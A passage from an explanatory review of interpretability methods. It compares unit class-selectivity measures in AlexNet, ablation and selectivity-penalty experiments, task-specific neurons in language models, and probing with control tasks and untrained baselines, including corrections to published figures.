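Gale and colleagues compared the measures on AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They sampled 233 units from the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 from the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the one after that (fc7). In fc7, 1,487 units (two-thirds of the sample) had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist.

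Part of the gap arises because CCMAS compares a class with the average of all the others. With 1,000 classes, that average can stay low even if the unit responds strongly to several of them. In the 2019 paper, Gale and colleagues calculated CCMAS for each unit's second-best class as well. The fc7 average was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the best class. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most was "orangutan", with 14%. A unit can therefore have a high CCMAS without responding much more strongly to one class than to every other class.

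High precision can be misleading too. Unit 1199 in fc6 had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies, and a CCMAS of 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch butterflies in the test set. The rest produced activations across the unit's whole range, and 72 didn't activate it at all. The network had classified all of these photographs correctly, so it must have recognised those 72 without any activation from this unit.

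Among the sampled units, the highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for another Monarch butterfly unit, number 255 in fc7. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the butterfly photographs did. The pattern was similar at 95% precision.

These results are strong evidence against calling the units butterfly detectors, but recall at perfect precision is a harsh test. A single unusual photograph among more than 720,000 can ruin a unit's score. The 2019 paper also measures AlexNet's output units, each of which is trained to respond to one assigned class. Before the final step that converts their activations into probabilities, these units had an average recall at perfect precision of only about 5%. The goldfinch unit was among the best at 8.4%, although almost all goldfinch images activated it more than most other images did. Since even units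 with an assigned class score this low, a hidden unit that scores 8% may still carry useful information about the class.

### Are 99% of the detections false alarms?

Gale and colleagues report that the unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, responded to Monarch butterflies, but over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not Monarch butterflies. The corresponding share was at least 96% for every unit they examined.

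They call this figure the false-alarm rate, but their methods section defines that rate as the share of non-butterflies that exceed the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. Since recall can't exceed 1, an informedness of 0.91 means that this unit's false-positive rate is at most 0.09, far below 99%.

The share of wrong detections is so high partly because precision depends on how common the class is, as the dog unit showed. Only 1,241 of the 721,536 images show Monarch butterflies, or about one in 580. A false-positive rate of 10% would produce about 72,000 false alarms, and even if the unit caught every butterfly, 98% of its detections would be wrong. With the highest rate that an informedness of 0.91 allows, 9%, there would be about 64,800 false alarms and the share would still be 98%. (The published figure of over 99% is slightly higher than the paper's other numbers permit.)

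If the test set had equal numbers of butterflies and other images, the same unit would be wrong in only about 8% of its detections. Even in the original test set, butterflies would be about 11 times as common among the detected images as among all images, so the unit carries information about them.

The false alarms still matter even though the class is rare, because AlexNet has to pick one class out of 1,000, and a unit that fires on 65,000 other photographs can't identify a butterfly by itself. A higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms but would also lower recall, as the top 60 images of unit 1199 show.

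The choice of threshold also affects the result. Maximum informedness weights recall and the false-positive rate equally, regardless of how many images are in each group. It therefore often favours a low threshold when the class is rare, which is where the share of false alarms is highest. A threshold chosen to balance precision and recall could give considerably better results. In the network, the next layer receives the activation itself, without any such threshold, and combines it with those of thousands of other units.

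### Synthesized images and bus units

Researchers also judge units by activation maximization, which generates images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 units and asked 333 people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, human label matches the class of the most activating photograph | Of these, human label matches the class with the highest CCMAS |
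|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

In the output layer, people usually recognised the class that training had assigned to the unit, so the method can work. In the hidden layers, recognisable images were rare and often suggested a different class from the other measures. For example, people saw dogs in the images for one conv5 unit, and its most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for "monitor".

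However, the zero in the conv5 row is based on only about 11 units. People also had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The low percentages therefore mean that few hidden units produced recognisable objects, though the remaining images may still have shared simpler features like these.

Gale and colleagues then examined three other networks, taking from each the unit that Network Dissection had matched to buses with the highest IoU. The units' precision was 0, 0.27 and 0.53, and their CCMAS was 0.52, 0.55 and 0.82. On average, all three responded more to buses than to other images, but the two sets of responses overlapped a great deal.

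This is good evidence that a unit with a high IoU may be poor at classifying whole photographs. It is weaker evidence against the unit's original label, because Network Dissection scores pixels, while ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. If a unit correctly responded to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "parking meter", the response would therefore count as a false alarm. Two of the three networks had also learned to classify scenes, in which a bus is often one of many objects.

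### Four ways to find face units

If the indices disagree about individual units, they will also disagree about how many selective units a network has. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested this on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. They used four criteria for face selectivity:

- an FSI above 0.3, which means a response roughly twice as strong to faces as to other images;
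- a d′ above 0.65;
- a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the activations instead of their sizes, with p below 0.001;
- a series of t-tests in which faces had to beat each of the other categories, with p below 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers first applied the criteria to single positions in the filters' activation maps. FSI classed up to 20% of these positions as face-selective, depending on the layer, while none of the other three criteria exceeded 3%. When the researchers summarised each filter's whole map as one number, d′ selected the most filters, up to 35%. A statement such as "20% of the units are face-selective" thus depends on both the criterion and whether researchers apply it to single positions or whole maps.

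The patchy unit suggests one reason for the gap. If its cat images were faces, its FSI of 0.90 would easily pass the criterion, but its d′ of 0.54 would be too low because its responses to faces vary so much. A single position in a map may respond to only a few of the faces, depending on where they are in the picture. Summarising the whole map evens out some of this variation, which could be why d′ selects so many more filters than single positions.

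Lado and Dobs also compared the rankings with one based on the effect of lesioning (ablating) each filter. In the last convolutional layer, FSI came closest to the lesion-based ranking, but the rank correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29. The other three criteria ranked the filters similarly to each other, but differently from both FSI and lesioning. None of the four is therefore a good substitute for testing which filters the network relies on.

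In a final test, Lado and Dobs took 96 filters selected by each of the four criteria and trained a linear classifier on each set's activations to tell 100 people's faces apart. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets, and they conclude that each criterion captures comparable information about the task. But the information may be spread so widely that many sets of 96 filters would do equally well, and they report no randomly chosen set for comparison. The classifier also had to distinguish one face from another, whereas the criteria select filters that distinguish faces from other things.

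### What should count as a detector?

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the dispute over "object detectors" is partly about terminology. On the strictest definition, only a unit with perfect recall and no false positives counts as one. They also consider a more moderate definition, which requires some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They accept that someone might defend an even lower standard, but think that "detector" implies more than 8% recall at perfect precision.

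How hard the moderate standard is to meet depends on the test set. For Monarch butterflies in the AlexNet experiment, even a unit with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate below 0.17% to meet it. In a test set with equal numbers of butterflies and other images, the same unit could fire on almost all of the other images and still pass.

Papers also differ in which units they call "detectors" or "localist". Martin points out that a detector was a unit with a precision above 0.75 in one study and a unit with an IoU above 0.04 in a later study from the same group. Another laboratory set the minimum localist score for a "localist" unit at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three papers. Martin found no natural boundary at such values in the distribution of scores from the 78 networks, and therefore treats class selectivity as a matter of degree.

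## Whether a network needs selective units

A high class selectivity score doesn't show that the network needs the unit. Ablation can test whether removing a selective unit harms a trained network. It can't show whether a network has to learn selective units in the first place, or whether it would do better with more of them, because it tests a network that has already learned to work with the units it has. Answering those two questions requires changing the training.

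### Removing units from trained networks

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time in three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's CCMAS, the index based on class means. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between CCMAS and the effect on the test loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing the others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

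Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but also measured the loss of accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of place, they removed a conv5 unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is an average over the 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by 0.06 points.

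The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so this measure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and removed single directions from the rotated version. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed real units. They also trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would lose the most accuracy when that unit was removed. On two other networks, the classifier was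 right for 38% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Class selectivity is therefore a useful predictor of which class depends most on a unit, though it is a poor predictor of the unit's effect on overall accuracy.

An audio model gave a similar result. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected how the model classified musical genres, while silencing randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

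### Pooled layers and redundant units

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively instead of one at a time. They trained small fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and reduced each unit's activation to "on" or "off". Their measure of class selectivity is

max over y of D_KL( P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T) )

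Here T is the unit's state, Y is the class, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 0 if the unit is on equally often for every class. They also ranked units by mutual information.

Amjad and colleagues found that the effect of removing units from a digit network depended on how they ranked the units. When they ranked all the units together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random, which seemed to confirm that informative units matter less. But when they ranked the units within each layer, removing the most informative or most selective ones usually did the most harm, at least in networks that set negative activations to zero.

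They explain the reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivity scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two units in a late layer have scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units, higher selectivity is associated with a smaller drop.

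Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer of their convolutional networks. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues' results were weaker in networks that used it. The two experiments also removed units differently, which matters if some units are redundant.

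The twin dog units in the first section showed how redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Amjad and colleagues found similar redundancy on a larger scale in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network. About 100 of its most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Removing any one of those units would probably have changed little, even though the network depended on them as a group. If selective units are more often redundant than other units, single-unit ablation will make them look unimportant.

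A network can also depend on units that are not selective. Suppose two units are each on half the time, and an image shows a dog whenever exactly one of them is on. Each unit is on for half of the dogs and half of the other images, so its class selectivity is 0. But removing either unit reduces accuracy to chance, because the other gives no information on its own about whether there is a dog.

### Training with less class selectivity

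To find out whether networks have to learn selective units, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added CCMAS to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean CCMAS

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain classifications. Leavitt and Morcos average class selectivity over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so wide layers don't dominate the mean. They leave out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. A negative α penalises class selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of 0 gives ordinary training. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

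| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean CCMAS | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 1.6-fold, from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3-fold, to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
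| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

These networks therefore did not need most of the class selectivity they normally learn, and ResNet18 did better with somewhat less of it. Rewarding class selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% when α was 5. The reward also left many ResNet20 units permanently inactive, but switching to an activation function that prevents this did not restore the lost accuracy.

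The effect of the penalty depended on the layer. Applying it only to the first three layers helped ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Applying it to the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, although rewarding it there still did harm.

A network's performance includes its robustness to altered images as well as its accuracy on ordinary ones. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that more class selectivity made networks less robust to naturalistic changes to images but helped them withstand adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to cause errors.

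### Did the selectivity move to other directions?

The penalty applies only to single units, so a network might avoid it by rotating its activations. Each unit would then look unselective, while a weighted combination of units could be as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

One test used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty only caused a rotation, a penalised network should be as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. In ResNet18, penalised networks were significantly further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty except the weakest. In ResNet20, they were further at every penalty. The penalty therefore does more than rotate the activations. But two layers can differ in many ways, so CCA alone doesn't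 show that selective directions have disappeared.

In the other check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for such directions by searching each layer for the rotation with the highest mean CCMAS. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, which is better evidence that class selectivity declined in all directions. But it always stayed above the units' own score and hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so some selective directions evidently survived near the output. The search also considered only sets of perpendicular directions, so it may understate the selectivity of features in superposition.

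A network could also lower its CCMAS by adding a constant to its activations, as with the raised unit in the previous section. But the penalty lowered precision too, and adding a constant doesn't change precision, so constants don't explain the whole effect.

### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked CCMAS while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then stayed high in the last of the network's four blocks of layers but dropped over the next few epochs in the earlier blocks.

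Ranadive and colleagues then penalised class selectivity in the earlier blocks, with an α of −20. Networks penalised from the start became significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, but starting the penalty after the first epoch or later left accuracy about the same. The researchers suggest that the network is almost linear at first, so later layers can use class-selective signals from earlier layers as a shortcut. On this view, the selective units in the earlier blocks of a trained network are mostly left over from that phase.

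When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after four epochs, accuracy recovered by about epoch 20, so early class selectivity may speed up learning without being essential to the final result. A mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference even from the start, which fits with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that mild penalties can be harmless or helpful.

A strong penalty may also disrupt early training for reasons other than the loss of selective units. Rewarding class selectivity in the first epochs also did harm, which suggests that a strong push in either direction may be disruptive. The ablations suggest that selective units play a limited role. Removing the most selective units from the earlier blocks did more harm early in training than later, but at every stage it did less harm than removing units at random. In the last block, it did more harm than random removal.

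### Unnecessary does not mean uninformative

These results don't show that selective units are uninformative. A network that still classifies well under the penalty must carry class information through all its layers. That information may lie in small differences between class means, or in combinations of units, such as the pair that jointly detected dogs.

The index also measures selectivity only for output classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit with an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle has a highest class mean of 1 and an average of 5/9 over the other nine classes. Its CCMAS is 0.29, even though it detects animals perfectly. A unit that detects a texture equally common in all ten classes would score 0. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for such features.

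A moderate penalty therefore still allows units that detect parts, textures or groups of classes. The 20-fold reduction in ResNet20 is more restrictive, because mean CCMAS fell to about 0.01. At that level, few units could respond like the animal unit unless a large constant activation hid the difference between classes. Units could still detect textures that are equally common in every class.

Finally, one network may rely on a unit that another could do without. An AlexNet trained with a penalty might learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but removing the bed unit from Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet still lowered its score on bedrooms by 15 points. To explain how a particular network works, researchers need to know what that network uses.

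### Specialised neurons in language models

Language models have no fixed set of image classes, so recent experiments look for neurons that specialise in a type of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. To estimate how much each neuron affects the answer, they gave each model two versions of a problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and multiplied the change in the neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the answer to that activation.

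Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and replaced their activations with those from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the damage from disrupting a few units was concentrated. But Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so the result doesn't show that a neuron's response preferences predict its importance.

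Experiments that choose units by their responses have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They used contrasting sets of inputs to find the units most active for mathematics or for reasoning about other people's thoughts. Removing units with low activation sometimes hurt performance more than removing the selected ones, and removing the mathematics units often hurt social reasoning more than removing the units selected for social reasoning.

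Results for grammar were more favourable but depended on how many units were removed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the top 0.5% of units had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar benchmark, compared with 0.97% for random units. Ablating 5% had an effect of 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units, so most of the damage at that level did not depend on which units were chosen.

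Ablation can also mislead. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that earlier evidence for a "language network" may come from removing outlier neurons, since setting neurons to zero can do damage unrelated to their role in the task. This objection is weaker against Han and colleagues, who got similar results with three kinds of replacement activation and found little damage outside the chosen domain.

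Some neurons may also be more selective in larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons with similar activation patterns across independently trained models, including language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. In the language models, they measured selectivity by how strongly a neuron's output weights favoured a few words or word fragments. The neurons shared across models became more selective as model size increased, while the rest remained unselective on average.

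The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so their proportion would fall by more than half. Ablating the shared neurons sharply reduced performance. But Dravid and colleagues selected these neurons because they recur across models, so the experiment doesn't show whether performance fell because the neurons are selective or because of something else they have in common.

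## Probe accuracy and control tasks

The scores in the previous sections describe single units, so they miss information spread across many units in a layer. A probe uses the whole layer at once. Its accuracy measures availability, meaning whether a property can be read from the activations, but that accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network.

### Two explanations for high accuracy

Part-of-speech tagging is a common test case. Researchers start with sentences in which linguists have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They run the sentences through the network and record an activation vector h for each word. A linear probe turns this vector into one probability per label:

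p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has a row of weights for each label, b adds a constant for each label, and softmax converts the results to positive numbers that sum to 1. Training adjusts A and b to give the correct labels high probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers, which let it combine activations in non-linear ways.

If a probe tags parts of speech with high accuracy, the network may encode them, or the probe may have learned to tag words from its own labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that when the activations preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, compares the probed network to a camera. Nobody would say that a camera has learned to classify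 images just because another network can classify its photographs.

The easiest shortcut for a part-of-speech probe is word identity, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data. This was right for 89.9% of the words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with 45 tags. A probe with 90% accuracy may therefore be extracting only the word's identity from the activations.

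### Probing an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman also probed an LSTM with random weights and compared it with LSTMs trained on language modelling, translation and similar tasks. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The table shows how accurately an MLP probe tagged parts of speech.

| Share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
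|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

Training the LSTM seems to add only about 3 points of probe accuracy with all the data, but 20 points with 1% of it. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags, the gain grew from about 8 points to 23.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained LSTM preserves the identities of neighbouring words, so that a probe trained on many examples can memorize combinations of words and their tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words. The untrained networks did this better than all the trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from preserving neighbouring words better.

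Untrained networks are still a hard baseline to beat. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a network that builds molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe score was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, and the gap was at most 0.036 for every property tested. But only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had clearly changed the network in ways these probes did not detect.

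A single random network is an imprecise baseline. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares six networks for brain-wave recordings with their untrained versions. The untrained version did at least as well as the trained one for three of the six networks on classifying sleep stages, and for three on recognising emotions. However, two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so a small gain over one of them could be due to chance.

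*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe could partly read the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. It also suggests randomising only some layers, or using a partly trained network, to narrow down where and when the information appears.

These baselines change the network and keep the labels. Control tasks keep the network and change the labels.

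### Building a control task

A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but its labels are meaningless. Hewitt and Liang set two requirements:

- **Structure:** the label depends only on the word type, meaning the word as an entry in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of "dog" gets the same label.
- **Randomness:** each word type gets its label by an independent random draw.

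The network can't have learned a control task's labels during its own training, because they are random. But each word type keeps the same label, so a probe that can recognize "dog" can memorize that word's label and apply it in new sentences.

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of the 45 tags, with probabilities matching the real tag frequencies. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", it is labeled an adverb throughout the training and test data.

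Their other task is to predict dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "The cat saw the dog", the word "cat" depends on "saw". The answer is a position in the sentence, so the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. The control therefore randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, the first word or the last word. If "the" is assigned the last-word rule, both occurrences of "the" attach to "dog".

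Memorization can't help with words that don't appear in the training data. If 95% of the test words appear there and guessing is right for 10% of the rest, control accuracy can reach at most 95.5%.

Hewitt and Liang define probe selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that detects only the identity of each word might get 90% on the real task by choosing each word's usual tag, and 95% on the control task, for a probe selectivity of −5 points. A probe that detects part of speech but can't distinguish one noun from another would do well on the real task and poorly on the control task.

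### Results for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. The results below are for the first layer, without regularization, which discourages a probe from fitting its training data too closely. The MLPs' hidden layers had 1,000 units. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, scoring each pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations.

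| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

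(The text of the paper gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe without regularization. The paper's own table gives 6.6, which matches the two accuracies, and lists 16.7 for the bilinear probe with dropout.)

On part-of-speech tagging, the one-layer MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it is far better at learning arbitrary labels. The extra accuracy may therefore come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Even the linear probe memorizes a lot, getting 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right.

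Control accuracy measures how well a probe can predict labels from word identities alone, but the same probe may rely on them less in the real task. Control accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the real accuracy comes from memorization. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of memorization in the real task by comparing the errors of ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often mistook words such as "Systems" in a company name for plural proper nouns, perhaps because they combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" that the linear probes couldn't combine.

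Probe selectivity is also hard to compare across tasks. The control task for dependency edges has only three rules, whereas the real task requires grammar. The one-layer MLP's negative score means that it was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one. This does not show that ELMo lacks syntactic information.

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective without losing much accuracy on the real task.

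| Restriction | Part of speech | Dependency edges |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller hidden layer or lower-rank weight matrix | Helped | Helped |
| Weight decay, which penalises large weights | Helped at suitable settings | Helped at suitable settings |
| Fewer training sentences | Helped | Reduced accuracy on the real task too much |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or hidden units during training | Little or no help for MLPs | Large gain for the bilinear probe, mixed results for MLPs |
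| Stopping training early | Little effect | Helped MLPs |

Reducing the MLP probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on part-of-speech tagging from 4.5 to 16.6, while accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Ten units are evidently enough to separate the real tags but leave much less room for memorizing thousands of unrelated labels. On dependency edges, weight decay raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

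Hewitt and Liang write that their chosen restrictions beat dropout in all cases, but the bilinear probe is an exception, scoring 7.9 with weight decay and 16.7 with dropout. Dropout was the most popular way of restricting probes at the time, so its failure on most MLPs mattered in practice. Because these settings have a large effect, probe selectivity also depends partly on the researcher's choices. Measures based on description length are designed to reduce this problem.

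### Which layer of ELMo is better?

Earlier studies had found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and added an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's initial word vectors.

| Layer | Linear: real task | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real task | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
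| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. The probe may be slightly more accurate on layer 1 because that layer is closer to the input, which makes word identity easier to access. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* suggests this explanation, but its results do not confirm it.

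The reversal is less clear for dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for all probes, but the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Accuracy was also 5.2 points higher on layer 1, a gap too large to dismiss as a side effect without further evidence.

The untrained LSTM shows why the two kinds of baseline should be used together. With an MLP probe, it reached 97.1% accuracy, slightly more than ELMo's layer 2, so on accuracy alone layer 2 seems to have gained nothing from training. But layer 2's control accuracy was 7.3 points lower. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 have less access to word identity and must rely on something that ELMo learned. This is plausible, though the layer could have lost the difference between "dog" and "cat" while still marking both as words that are usually nouns, which would be a kind of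 part-of-speech information that doesn't depend on context.

### When shuffled labels measure nothing but chance

Descriptions of control tasks often leave out the requirement that labels stay fixed for each word type. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If researchers shuffle the labels separately for every example, "dog" may be an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next. A probe can still memorize its training examples, but this gives it no help with the test labels, which are independent of them. With K equally common labels, the expected accuracy of any probe is 1/K, and so

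probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − chance

Subtracting a probe's accuracy on labels shuffled for every example from its real accuracy gives a score that doesn't depend on how well the probe can memorize. On ELMo's first layer, the expected difference in this score between the linear probe and the one-layer MLP is 0.1 points, the same as the difference between their real accuracies. Their probe selectivity differs by 21.5 points.

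*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Probes on 13 language models classified the evidence supplied with a question into one of three states, with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy was 0.332. The difference is evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels, as the paper concludes, but a probe that had memorized all its training data would also have scored about one third on the shuffled test set.

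Shuffling each example is still a good check for errors. If control accuracy is well above chance, information may have leaked from the test data into training. But control accuracy at chance doesn't rule out memorization in the real task.

The formula for selectivity also varies. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) shuffles labels to create the control task, then divides the difference between task and control accuracy by control accuracy. If control accuracy is at chance, a probe with 75% task accuracy scores 0.5 on a balanced two-way task and 2.0 on a balanced four-way task. Without the division, the differences are 25 and 50 percentage points.

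#### A control in which every question is new

Fixing the labels is not enough if the labelled items never reappear in the test data. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied vision-language models that generate internal vectors, called latents, between processing an image and answering a question about it. They probed for the correct answer (A, B, C or D) in both the state from which the model produces its answer and the latent it feeds back into itself.

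For the control, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 191 questions a fixed random letter. They trained the probe on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. Every test question was new to the probe, so any letters it had memorized were useless and its expected accuracy was 25%. The control therefore could not show that the probe lacked the capacity to memorize, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way.

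The 25% baseline is also too low for the real task. The correct answers are unevenly distributed, with 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds, so always answering A would be right 37% of the time. At the answer state, the probes scored between 48.7% and 69.1% across five versions of the model. That is 12 to 32 points above the 37% baseline, compared with 24 to 44 points above 25%.

At the latent, four versions scored between 32.5% and 35.6%, which is lower than always answering A would score. The fifth scored 41.9%. The paper reports a probe selectivity below 10 points for all five, but with a control probe at chance (25%), the fifth version's selectivity would be about 17 points. To bring it below 10, the control probe would have needed to score almost 32%, more than two standard errors above chance. The answer is still much easier to read at the answer state than at the latent, so these corrections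 don't change the main contrast.

#### Word types that recur and n-grams that don't

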